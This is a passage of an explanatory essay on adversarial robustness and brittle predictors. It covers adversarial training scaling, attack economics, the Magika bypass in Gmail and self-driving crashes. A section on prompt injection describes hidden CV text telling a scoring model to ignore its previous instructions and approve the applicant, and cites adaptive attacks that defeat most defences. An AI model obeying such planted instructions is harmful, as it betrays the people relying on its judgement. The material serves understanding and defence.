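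$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \text{proj}_\Delta\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\text{loss}(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta$ shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and each value moves by $\alpha$, typically 2/255, in the direction that increases it. If a value moves past the limit, the projection, $\text{proj}_\Delta$, returns it to the limit. After about ten such steps, training updates the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each round of this training takes about nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training.

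With it, they reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and 93.68% on unaltered images. The previous record under AutoAttack was 71.07%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28% without retraining. It modified an adversarially trained network to replace internal values close to their average with the average itself. This removes many of the small shifts that an attack relies on and hardly affects accuracy on unaltered images.

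That result was still the best in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers. The ranking may lag behind the latest research, since its newest CIFAR-10 models dated from 2024. The leading model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, almost the same share as the ordinary network that Yang and colleagues trained, whose accuracy fell to 0% under attacks of this size. Two networks with nearly equal test scores can therefore differ by 75 points in adversarial robustness, and specialised training accounts for most of the difference.

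This robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The best classifier without adversarial training gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images right, and the most robust model makes about 13 times as many errors. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points. The trade-off may not be unavoidable, as the dispute between Tsipras and Yang showed, but a developer who wants robustness today has to accept lower accuracy.

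Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether more of the same training would solve the problem. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of computer-generated data, and fitted a formula for the loss. With perfect image quality, it becomes

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ here is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains however large they get. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at around 90%. Even approaching human performance this way would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their own best model needed.

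Invalid images help explain the predicted ceiling. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong. They and GPT-4 often got these wrong too, and the researchers judged 727 of them invalid, because the original object was no longer recognisable or the picture now seemed to show something else. One attacked image of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to them. Such changes are not perturbations in the sense used here, because they alter the correct answer.

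If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The standard test therefore makes the network look further from perfect than it is, but the network still trails people by about 17 points on images that people can recognise. The human figures come from three researchers looking at images designed to fool a network, so they do not measure how well people would resist attacks designed to fool people.

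### Larger language models and longer reasoning

Model size alone gives language models little protection against attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a study of several model families and attacks on classification tasks, found that without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Adversarial training was more effective per example on larger models, but each example also took more computation. On balance, larger models needed more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

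The study also compared how much attackers and defenders gain from additional computation. In all the models, attacks improved faster than adversarial training could counter them. On a spam-detection task, a defender who used ten times as much computation for adversarial training could expect an attacker to catch up with less than a tenfold increase. Larger models started from a better position, however, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* suggests that defenders could gain the advantage in the long run if developers keep increasing both model size and adversarial training.

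Developers can also let a model compute for longer before it answers, which reasoning models do by writing out intermediate steps. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning and tested them against a variety of attacks. In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as computation increased. This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view, because a general improvement in capability protected the models without adversarial training for these tasks. Important exceptions included settings in which more computation did not help.

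Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek R1, but only when the attacker could not access the reasoning. When the attacker could, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This may be because each step is another chance to reveal something harmful, which the attacker can read even if the final answer leaves it out. If each step independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing something harmful, 100 steps would reveal something about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63% of the time.

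*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) also found that longer reasoning improves robustness much more in models that are already fairly robust, and that differences in model size do not explain this pattern. The proposed explanation is that reasoning helps a model handle an attacked input only if the parts of that input resemble its training data. If so, developers can get more protection from the same amount of reasoning by first training the model on some attacked data, and longer reasoning can supplement this adversarial training but not replace it.

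### How much robustness is enough

Current models are already robust enough for some uses. Romanou and colleagues found that typos barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on a broad knowledge test, and a student using it to revise for an exam can tolerate such a small drop. According to Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. Aviation has a far stricter standard, with a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

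The requirement is even stricter when an attacker can keep trying. KataGo's best result against the separately trained attacker was a 4% loss rate, which would be excellent in a tournament. But if each game were an independent attempt to break into a system, and one win were enough, an attacker who played 50 games would have about an 87% chance of succeeding.

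## When a failure mode becomes a security weakness

Most of a predictor's errors are useless to an attacker. If a spam filter mistakes a poem for an advertisement, no spammer gains anything. An error is exploitable if it meets five conditions:

1. The attacker can find it.
2. The attacker can reproduce it, because the same input or the same kind of change causes it again.
3. The attacker can reuse it on other copies of the predictor, or on other models.
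4. The attacker gains more from it than the attack costs.
5. The attacker can use it before the defender responds.

An attacker who can test directly on one valuable target does not need the third condition, but most attackers find an error in one place and use it in another.

Padded spam often meets all five. A spammer can send test messages to an account of their own and see which ones reach the inbox. A message that gets through once will probably get through again, in every mailbox behind the same filter. Whether this pays depends on four numbers. If each test costs $c$, a share $r$ of tests succeed, each later use earns $v$, and the attacker gets $n$ uses before the defender responds, the profit is

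$$nv-\frac{c}{r},$$

because it takes $1/r$ tests on average to find an error. Suppose a test costs one cent, one in 10,000 succeeds, and each delivered message earns a tenth of a cent. Finding the error costs $100, so the spammer breaks even after 100,000 messages. If the provider blocks the message after 50,000, the spammer loses $50. If the provider takes longer and a million get through, the spammer makes $900. The filter is equally accurate in both cases.

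### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Whether an error meets these conditions depends on who is attacking. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge of the learning process, according to a summary by the OECD. The attacker may want to stop the system working, make its answers wrong or extract private information. Fooling a trained predictor with a chosen input, which the taxonomy calls evasion, is usually an attempt to make its answers wrong.

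What the attacker can do includes which inputs they may submit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of freedom:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody could notice | The doctored photograph of a pig |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright detector |
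| Any input that does not look suspicious | A banned person in disguise who has to get past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Any input with the required content | Spam that has to deliver an advertisement, or malware that has to work |
| Any input at all | Whatever a thief shows to a stolen phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face |

The people who see the input sometimes want the attack to succeed. Viewers of the illegal stream, for example, want it to get through, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Limiting the changes to ones viewers could not notice would make the attacker's job harder for no benefit.

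Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that fits the first row, where attackers need their changes to be unnoticeable. They found no convincing example, only cases where this would be a convenience. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed something close to this requirement, usually by giving the attacker a random image and a tight limit on how much each pixel could change.

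A defence that works under that limit can fail without it. For the MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available, which nobody had broken within its intended limit. When they let an attacker change the background freely, as long as the digit stayed readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. An attacker using another kind of visible change needed no knowledge of the classifier, and half of the searches found an error within about six tries.

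The risk also depends on who moves first. If attackers have to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. But a defender who has to release a predictor first lets attackers study it and look for whatever it still gets wrong, as the researchers did with each new version of KataGo.

### Why the error rate is the wrong measure

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

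$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

A developer who reports only that a system resists 99% of attacks leaves out how many attempts an attacker gets, which an attacker would want to know.

The calculation fails when attempts are not independent. Sending the same input 100 times to a predictor that always gives the same answer is no better than sending it once. The chance of success may also depend more on the attacker than on the attempt. If specially designed glasses let one person in 100 pass as someone else, the other 99 will fail however often they try. But an organisation that can test 100 recruits still has a 63% chance of finding someone who can get in. Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the calculation predicts.

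Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. If an account locks after five, the chance of breaking into it falls to 4.9%. But an attacker who doesn't care which account they get can make five attempts on each of 1,000 accounts and expect to break into about 49.

The simplest way for an attacker to find an error is to submit ordinary, unmodified inputs and hope the predictor gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Their example is Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. People with no apparent expertise in machine learning posted its mistakes on Twitter, including plain photographs of a granola bar and a traffic cone. Many defences against tiny changes to inputs make this attack easier, because they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that a system with a higher test error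 is less secure. They also expect a classifier to be easier to attack if it misclassifies more of the inputs available to the attacker.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a separate passage of the same paper. He argues that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. In ordinary use, how often people meet an error matters. Security depends more on whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it and use it on many models. Goodfellow's example is a simple calculation that turns each image into one particular altered copy. Together, these copies have no volume, just as a line has no area, but most undefended models get nearly all of them wrong. An attacker who knows the calculation doesn't need to search the rest of the space.

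Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, takes this further by considering attackers who repeat themselves. Standard tests of robustness draw each starting image independently. An attacker can instead try inputs until one fails, then submit that one again and again. If the predictor's error rate is $r$ and the attacker can submit $m$ inputs, the error rate under this attack is about

$$\tilde r=\frac{m-1/r}{m}.$$

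If a classifier is right 98% of the time, an attacker needs 50 tries on average to find an input it gets wrong. By resubmitting that input, the attacker can make the classifier wrong on about 99.5% of 10,000 submissions. To keep that share down to 5%, the classifier's ordinary error rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and lower still if the attacker had more submissions. Goodfellow thinks many tasks contain too many ambiguous inputs for any classifier to be that accurate.

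Making a model's answers partly random does not solve the problem. If the model gets even one input wrong more often than right, an attacker who finds that input can keep the error rate above 50% by submitting it repeatedly. Goodfellow suggests models that keep changing after release, so that an error an attacker finds may not last, but he offers this as a research direction, not a tested defence.

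The error rate still matters to an attacker who has to guess, because it determines how many failures to expect before the first success. At a guarded entrance, each failure risks arrest, so a low error rate may deter people from trying. That deterrent largely disappears if attackers can buy the same face-recognition system and practise at home.

A detector of fake images gives even less protection. Someone who wants to damage a politician can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts and see which ones the detector flags. They need only one of them to pass. A detector that is 99% accurate could do harm, because people would find a fake more credible after the detector had approved it.

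### Errors that work on more than one model

An attacker can look for errors on their own model, but this helps only if the same errors occur on the target. Copies of a commercial product often have the same parameters, so an error found on one will work on the others. Different models may share errors too, as Szegedy's experiment with models trained on different halves of the MNIST images showed. But Nakkiran constructed errors that rarely carried over to other models, so an attacker cannot assume that an error will work on the target.

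Keeping the parameters secret can help a defender. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label. The classifier labeled 3.9% of images correctly when the attacker could use its parameters, and 36.5% when the attacker had to prepare the images on another model.

However, results like the second depend on which other model the attacker uses, and a defender cannot control that choice by keeping their own model secret. An earlier defence had scored 66.6% against attacks prepared on other models. When Kannan and colleagues prepared attacks on one of their own robust models, the same defence's accuracy fell to 47.1%. Its earlier score therefore reflected weak attacks as well as the strength of the defence.

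### How common attacks must be to justify a robust model

Robustness usually costs some accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it is worth having only if attacks are common or harmful enough. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $a$ without attack and $b$ under attack, and a robust model has $a'$ and $b'$. If attackers supply a share $q$ of the inputs, the robust model gets more answers right when

$$(1-q)a'+qb'>(1-q)a+qb.$$

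Rearranging gives the share of attacked inputs above which the robust model is better:

$$q>\frac{a-a'}{(a-a')+(b'-b)}.$$

The numerator is the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs, and $b'-b$ is the accuracy gained under attack. A robust model that loses 2 points and gains 38 is better when attacks make up more than 5% of inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this with adversarial logit pairing, a defence Kannan and colleagues had proposed for ImageNet that trains a model to give similar internal scores to an image and its attacked version. They calculate that a model with this defence would be preferable to one without it if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Kannan and colleagues had reported that the defence raised accuracy under attack from 0.7% to 27.9%. Given that 27.2-point gain, the 7.1% threshold implies that the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by about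 2.1 points.

The gain disappeared under a stronger attack. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. When they let the attack run for up to 1,000 steps, instead of the 10 used in the original evaluation, accuracy fell to 0.6%. That is slightly below the 0.7% reported for an undefended model, so on those figures no number of attacks would justify the defence. Even if the stronger attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero, the threshold would be about 78%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their original figures came from different models, which they had not released.

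Any figure for accuracy under attack is provisional, because someone may find a better attack. In a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a defence from a leading security conference. Changing one character in the defence's evaluation code reduced its accuracy under attack to 5%. A threshold calculated from published figures is therefore probably too low.

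For the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel compared, the threshold is about 7.3%. This is based on accuracies of 93.6% without an attack and 75.3% under attack for the most robust classifier, and 99.5% and zero for the best ordinary one.

These thresholds apply when all errors are equally harmful. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 7.3% threshold falls to about 0.08%. A bank might therefore want a robust model even if fewer than one payment in a thousand is an attack. But a provider whose users would rather see some spam than lose a real message might put more weight on ordinary errors.

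The share of attacks also depends on which model the defender chooses, because attackers try more often when attacks succeed. Suppose a social network is choosing between two image filters that are as accurate as these two classifiers, and 1% of uploads are attacks. The ordinary filter would classify 98.5% of uploads correctly and the robust one 93.4%, so the network chooses the ordinary filter. Attackers then discover that they can always get past it, and attacks rise to 20% of uploads. The ordinary filter now classifies 79.6% of uploads correctly, while the robust one would classify 89.9% of the same uploads correctly.

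A company with a robust model can also make the opposite mistake. It may see few attacks and decide that it never needed the robustness, which may be what keeps attackers away. In both cases the company has to estimate how many attacks there would be if it chose differently, and it can't learn that from its own records.

### Do attackers have easier options?

Sceptics argue that the fourth condition usually fails because attackers have an easier option. Researchers have designed altered stop signs that fool vision systems, but designing one takes effort and expertise, and the sign may not fool the model in a real car. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any weather and from any angle. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them down.

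In other popular examples, a simpler attack may also work better than fooling the model. A driver could try to design a number plate that speed cameras misread, but this might only send the photograph to a person for review. A cover or some fake mud would hide the plate from both the camera and the reviewer. Someone who alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount risks having the payment quickly reversed when a bank employee looks at the cheque, so ordinary forgery may be more effective.

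Incident records give the sceptics some support. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no real incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient-based attacks.

They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. A small selection of the others used tricks that people had known about for decades.

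Apruzzese and colleagues also criticise how researchers measure the effort an attack takes. Researchers usually count queries, the number of times an attacker tests an input on the predictor. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winning team submitted last. Both teams had relied only on their knowledge of the field. A criminal paying for people's time might therefore prefer the third-placed team's approach.

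Other work reaches similar conclusions. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds that attackers have methods other than generating adversarial examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases of "real-world" attacks and finds that many happened in academic settings or involved no malice. It argues that defenders can reduce most of the risk with ordinary security measures. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't see the parameters of network intrusion detection systems or easily query them, and that there is still no concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients to evade one.

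The sceptics have good evidence about how attackers find errors, but weaker evidence about whether attackers exploit them. Someone who gets a phishing page past a detector with an old trick has still found an input that the predictor gets wrong. Premise 3 requires only that such inputs arrive, whether the attacker calculated them or guessed. Their evidence suggests that defenders should worry first about simple changes.

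The absence of recorded incidents is also hard to interpret. If a malicious file gets past a detector, the detector records it as harmless, and even an investigator who finds the file later may not be able to tell how the attacker made it. Apruzzese and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Where fooling the predictor is the easiest way in

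Attackers often have to get past the predictor itself to get what they want. The stop-sign argument doesn't apply in these cases, because attackers have no equivalent of knocking over the sign. Spammers have to get past the filter to reach an inbox, and people who illegally stream boxing matches have to get past the copyright detector to keep their audience. Both kinds of attack are common, and the attackers make large, obvious changes because nothing limits them to small ones. The brittle predictor is therefore a security weakness, although each successful attack usually does little harm.

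The evidence of attacks on face verification comes more from demonstrations than from crimes. If a guard is watching the entrance, Gilmer and colleagues expect an intruder to prefer a realistic mask to glasses that fool only the camera, because the mask might fool the guard too. No guard watches a stolen phone, and they cite successful attacks on the iPhone X's face recognition, but a demonstration on one phone does not show that thieves find such attacks worthwhile. A thief can make few attempts if the phone asks for a passcode after a few failures, and may be content to sell the phone for parts.

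Malware authors can disguise a file in several ways, so it is less obvious that they would attack a predictor's weaknesses. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) agree that attackers choose the easiest method, and present Gmail as a case where adversarial examples were the easiest. Gmail receives too many files to run every scanner on each attachment. It first checks for known malware, then identifies the file's type so that it can send PDFs to a PDF scanner and programs to a program scanner. It identifies file types partly with a neural network called Magika.

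Google adopted Magika, which identified file types more accurately than the older rules, so 11% more files reached specialised scanners. But its developers acknowledged that they had not designed it to withstand attacks. Disguising a malicious document from the document scanner would take an attacker a lot of work. It was easier to make Magika mistake the document for another type of file, so that it went to a scanner not designed for documents.

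Nasr and colleagues found that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time. They also showed that such files could get through the whole system. Their attack did not have to transfer from another model, because Google had published Magika and was using the same parameters in Gmail. The researchers worked with Gmail's engineers and sent the files only to themselves.

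Researchers carried out this attack as a test, and it does not show that criminals had used the same weakness. But it answers the sceptics even under their own assumptions. The attack was attractive because the other route was harder, and an attacker would gain more by avoiding the specialised scanners as they improved. It was possible because Google had added a more accurate predictor to a system whose security then depended on it.

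Google has since deployed a stronger version. According to Nasr and colleagues, an attacker with considerable resources would have to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. Nobody knows how to remove the predictor's errors completely, so they aimed to make the attack difficult enough that the predictor would no longer be the weakest part of the system. They acknowledge that the number of bytes is only a rough measure of that difficulty. Malware authors can change thousands of bytes if the program still works, and the result doesn't have to convince a human reader.

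### When a model takes instructions from what it reads

Attackers may also have no easier option than exploiting a failure mode when they target language models. A developer typically combines their own instructions with outside text, such as an email or a web page, and gives both to the model. In prompt injection, the outside text contains instructions that the model follows.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV. The hidden text does not make the applicant better qualified, so it should not affect the score. If it does, the model is brittle, and the applicant has exploited that weakness without access to the recruiter's computer.

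The article's title compares this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. The attacker types a command into a box meant for data, such as a name, and the database carries it out. Developers can prevent this with queries that keep commands and data separate, so that the database treats whatever the user types as data.

Language models have no equivalent separation. They predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, or mark which parts are data, and both make attacks harder. But David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as reliably as SQL injection. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and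 colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models. Most had reported almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations, often on fixed sets of examples, but failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them.

Prompt injection can meet the five conditions unusually easily. Writing text takes little effort, and many products may rely on the same model, so an attacker who finds wording that works in one product may be able to reuse it in others. If the defender blocks that wording, the attacker can try another.

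What an attacker gains depends on what the model can do. A model that only summarises emails can give its user a misleading summary, while one that can also send emails might forward private messages to a stranger. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can use. He also recommends that a model reading text from someone have no more privileges than that person.

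David C says that people regularly report prompt injection attacks on systems that use generative AI. OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks them first on its list of risks for applications built on language models. The reports and the ranking are good evidence that these attacks matter outside the laboratory, though they don't show how often criminals succeed or how much damage they do.

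The history of SQL injection suggests that the damage could come years after an attack is first described. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. After about a decade of data leaks, safer methods became the default and the attacks became rare. David C warns of a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications. Developers do not yet have a reliable way to separate instructions from data in these models.

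## How brittle predictions cause accidents without an attacker

A predictor can meet an input it gets wrong without anyone having put it there. Heavy use or changed conditions are enough. The expected harm over a year is the product of five numbers:

$$H=N\times p_h\times p_e\times p_u\times S.$$

$N$ is the number of uses, and $p_h$ is the chance that a use involves a hazardous input, one on which a wrong answer could hurt somebody. $p_e$ is the chance that the predictor gets such an input wrong, $p_u$ is the chance that nothing catches the error, and $S$ is the average harm from an uncaught error.

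Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars covers 100 million miles a year, and a child runs into the road once every 100,000 miles. That makes 1,000 encounters a year. If the cars misjudge 1% of them, and something else prevents harm in four out of five of those cases, the fleet hurts two children a year. Yet it misjudges a child on only ten of its 100 million miles, so its accuracy per mile is 99.99999%.

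An attacker changes every factor:

| Factor | In an accident | In an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | Grows with the fleet | The attacker keeps trying until someone stops them |
| Chance of a hazardous input | Depends on roads, weather and other people | Close to 1, because the attacker supplies the input |
| Chance of error on it | An average over the hazards that happen to occur | Close to 1 once the attacker has found an error that repeats |
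| Chance that nothing catches the error | Depends on the backups | The attacker drops the attempts that fail and repeats the ones that get through |
| Severity | An average over whoever happens to be there | The attacker picks a target worth the effort |

Halving $p_e$ halves the expected harm from accidents, whereas an attacker who needs only one error may just search for twice as long.

The formula is easy to misuse because the chances can rise together. Suppose a tenth of a fleet's miles are in heavy rain, which triples $p_h$, $p_e$ and $p_u$. Harm per mile is then 27 times as high in the rain as in dry weather. A developer who averages each chance over all miles and multiplies the averages will get less than half the fleet's true average harm per mile.

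### Too many kinds of rare event

Nobody can list every hazardous input a car might meet. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, call the road an open world and argue that driving on it without a human greatly widens the range of safety concerns. Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, describe the "long-tail challenge" as a seemingly endless supply of improbable but dangerous situations, and say that nobody had defined it rigorously.

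Developers of self-driving cars can deal with surprises by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this may not work if the surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that each kind is rare but there are so many kinds that together they make up much of the risk.

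Suppose a new fleet meets one unforeseen dangerous event per million miles, and its engineers permanently fix each kind of event the first time they see it. If there are $K$ equally rare kinds, the chance that a particular kind has not yet turned up after $M$ million miles is about $e^{-M/K}$. As all the kinds are equally rare, this is also the expected share of the original risk that remains. After a billion miles, $M$ is 1,000:

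| Number of kinds | Each kind happens once in | Share of the risk left after a billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million miles | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 1 billion miles | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 billion miles | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 trillion miles | 99.9% |

If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the engineers have almost certainly seen and fixed them all. If there are a million, they have fixed about 1,000, or 0.1%, and the next million miles will be almost as dangerous as the first. The engineers could not have distinguished the two cases by the fleet's initial rate of surprises, because it was the same in both.

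Early progress can also mislead engineers. Suppose half the risk comes from 100 kinds of event and the other half from a million kinds. After the first billion miles, almost all the risk from the 100 kinds is gone, and the rate of surprises has fallen by about 50%. The second billion miles lowers it by less than half a percentage point more, although engineers extrapolating from the first billion would expect it to halve again.

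The rarest events may also matter most. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a severe crash to winning a lottery in reverse. A predictor trained on ordinary tickets would probably never see a grand prize, even though it is one of the most important facts about the lottery.

This arithmetic may be too pessimistic, because engineers do not have to wait for every kind of event to occur. A car that has learned to stop for a fallen tree may also stop for a fallen lamp post. Koopman accepts that engineers can help by generalising from what they have seen to whole classes of unusual situations. But the number of kinds depends on which situations the predictor treats as different, and this can differ from how people group them. For example, the ring attacks on KataGo were many different tricks for the program, although people saw them as one.

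### How many miles would show that a fleet is safe

Human drivers rarely kill anyone, so comparing their death rate with that of self-driving cars takes a lot of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from American figures for 2013, when 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They then calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher.

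The calculation is the one used earlier for a predictor that passes 10,000 tests, with miles in place of tests. If the true rate is $R$ deaths per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is about $e^{-Rn}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{R}=\frac{2.996}{1.09\times 10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years.

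The answer also depends on which human drivers the cars have to match. In lecture slides, Koopman (2023) gives 2019 death rates that range from 0.51 per 100 million miles in Massachusetts to 1.73 in South Carolina. Showing that the cars match the Massachusetts rate would take about 587 million miles without a death, compared with about 173 million for South Carolina. Average death rates also include crashes by drunk or speeding drivers, and the average car is more than ten years old. A new self-driving car could therefore have a lower death rate than the average and still be less safe than a new car with a sober driver.

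The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate the experience gathered so far. A developer may therefore never complete the 275 million miles with one version of the software.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. A computer was driving, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct its predictions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

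The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, while travelling at about 44 mph. It had to label her before it could predict her path. If it labelled an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle or a bicycle, it generally predicted that the object would travel along that lane. If it labelled the object "other", it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the car stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

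| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between along the left lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
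| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The woman was walking from the left towards the car's lane, and a few of her successive positions would have shown this. But the system discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. Even when it kept a label long enough to build up a new history, it predicted the wrong path because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

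At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that this would no longer work and that it could not stop in time within its braking limits. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. When the delay ended, the car sounded an alarm and began planning a gradual slowdown, but it hit her at 39 mph.

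An earlier correct prediction would have left the car enough time to stop. It was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it needed about 42 metres to stop. Even a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the crash, with about 50 metres left, would have been just in time.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. The crash is also imperfect evidence about accurate predictors, because the system was still under development, no test score shows how accurate it was, and engineers had chosen the rules that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. But it shows how ordinary behavior can produce a hazardous input. Other people push bicycles,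 cross away from crosswalks and go out at night, and none of this should change whether a car stops for them.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's robotaxis are better evidence because they had driven over 100 million miles before regulators began investigating how they behaved around school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In one case that led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025, a Waymo vehicle in Georgia stopped for a bus, then drove around its front, near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm.

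Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses and asked the company to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would do so. Waymo refused and announced a recall instead, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

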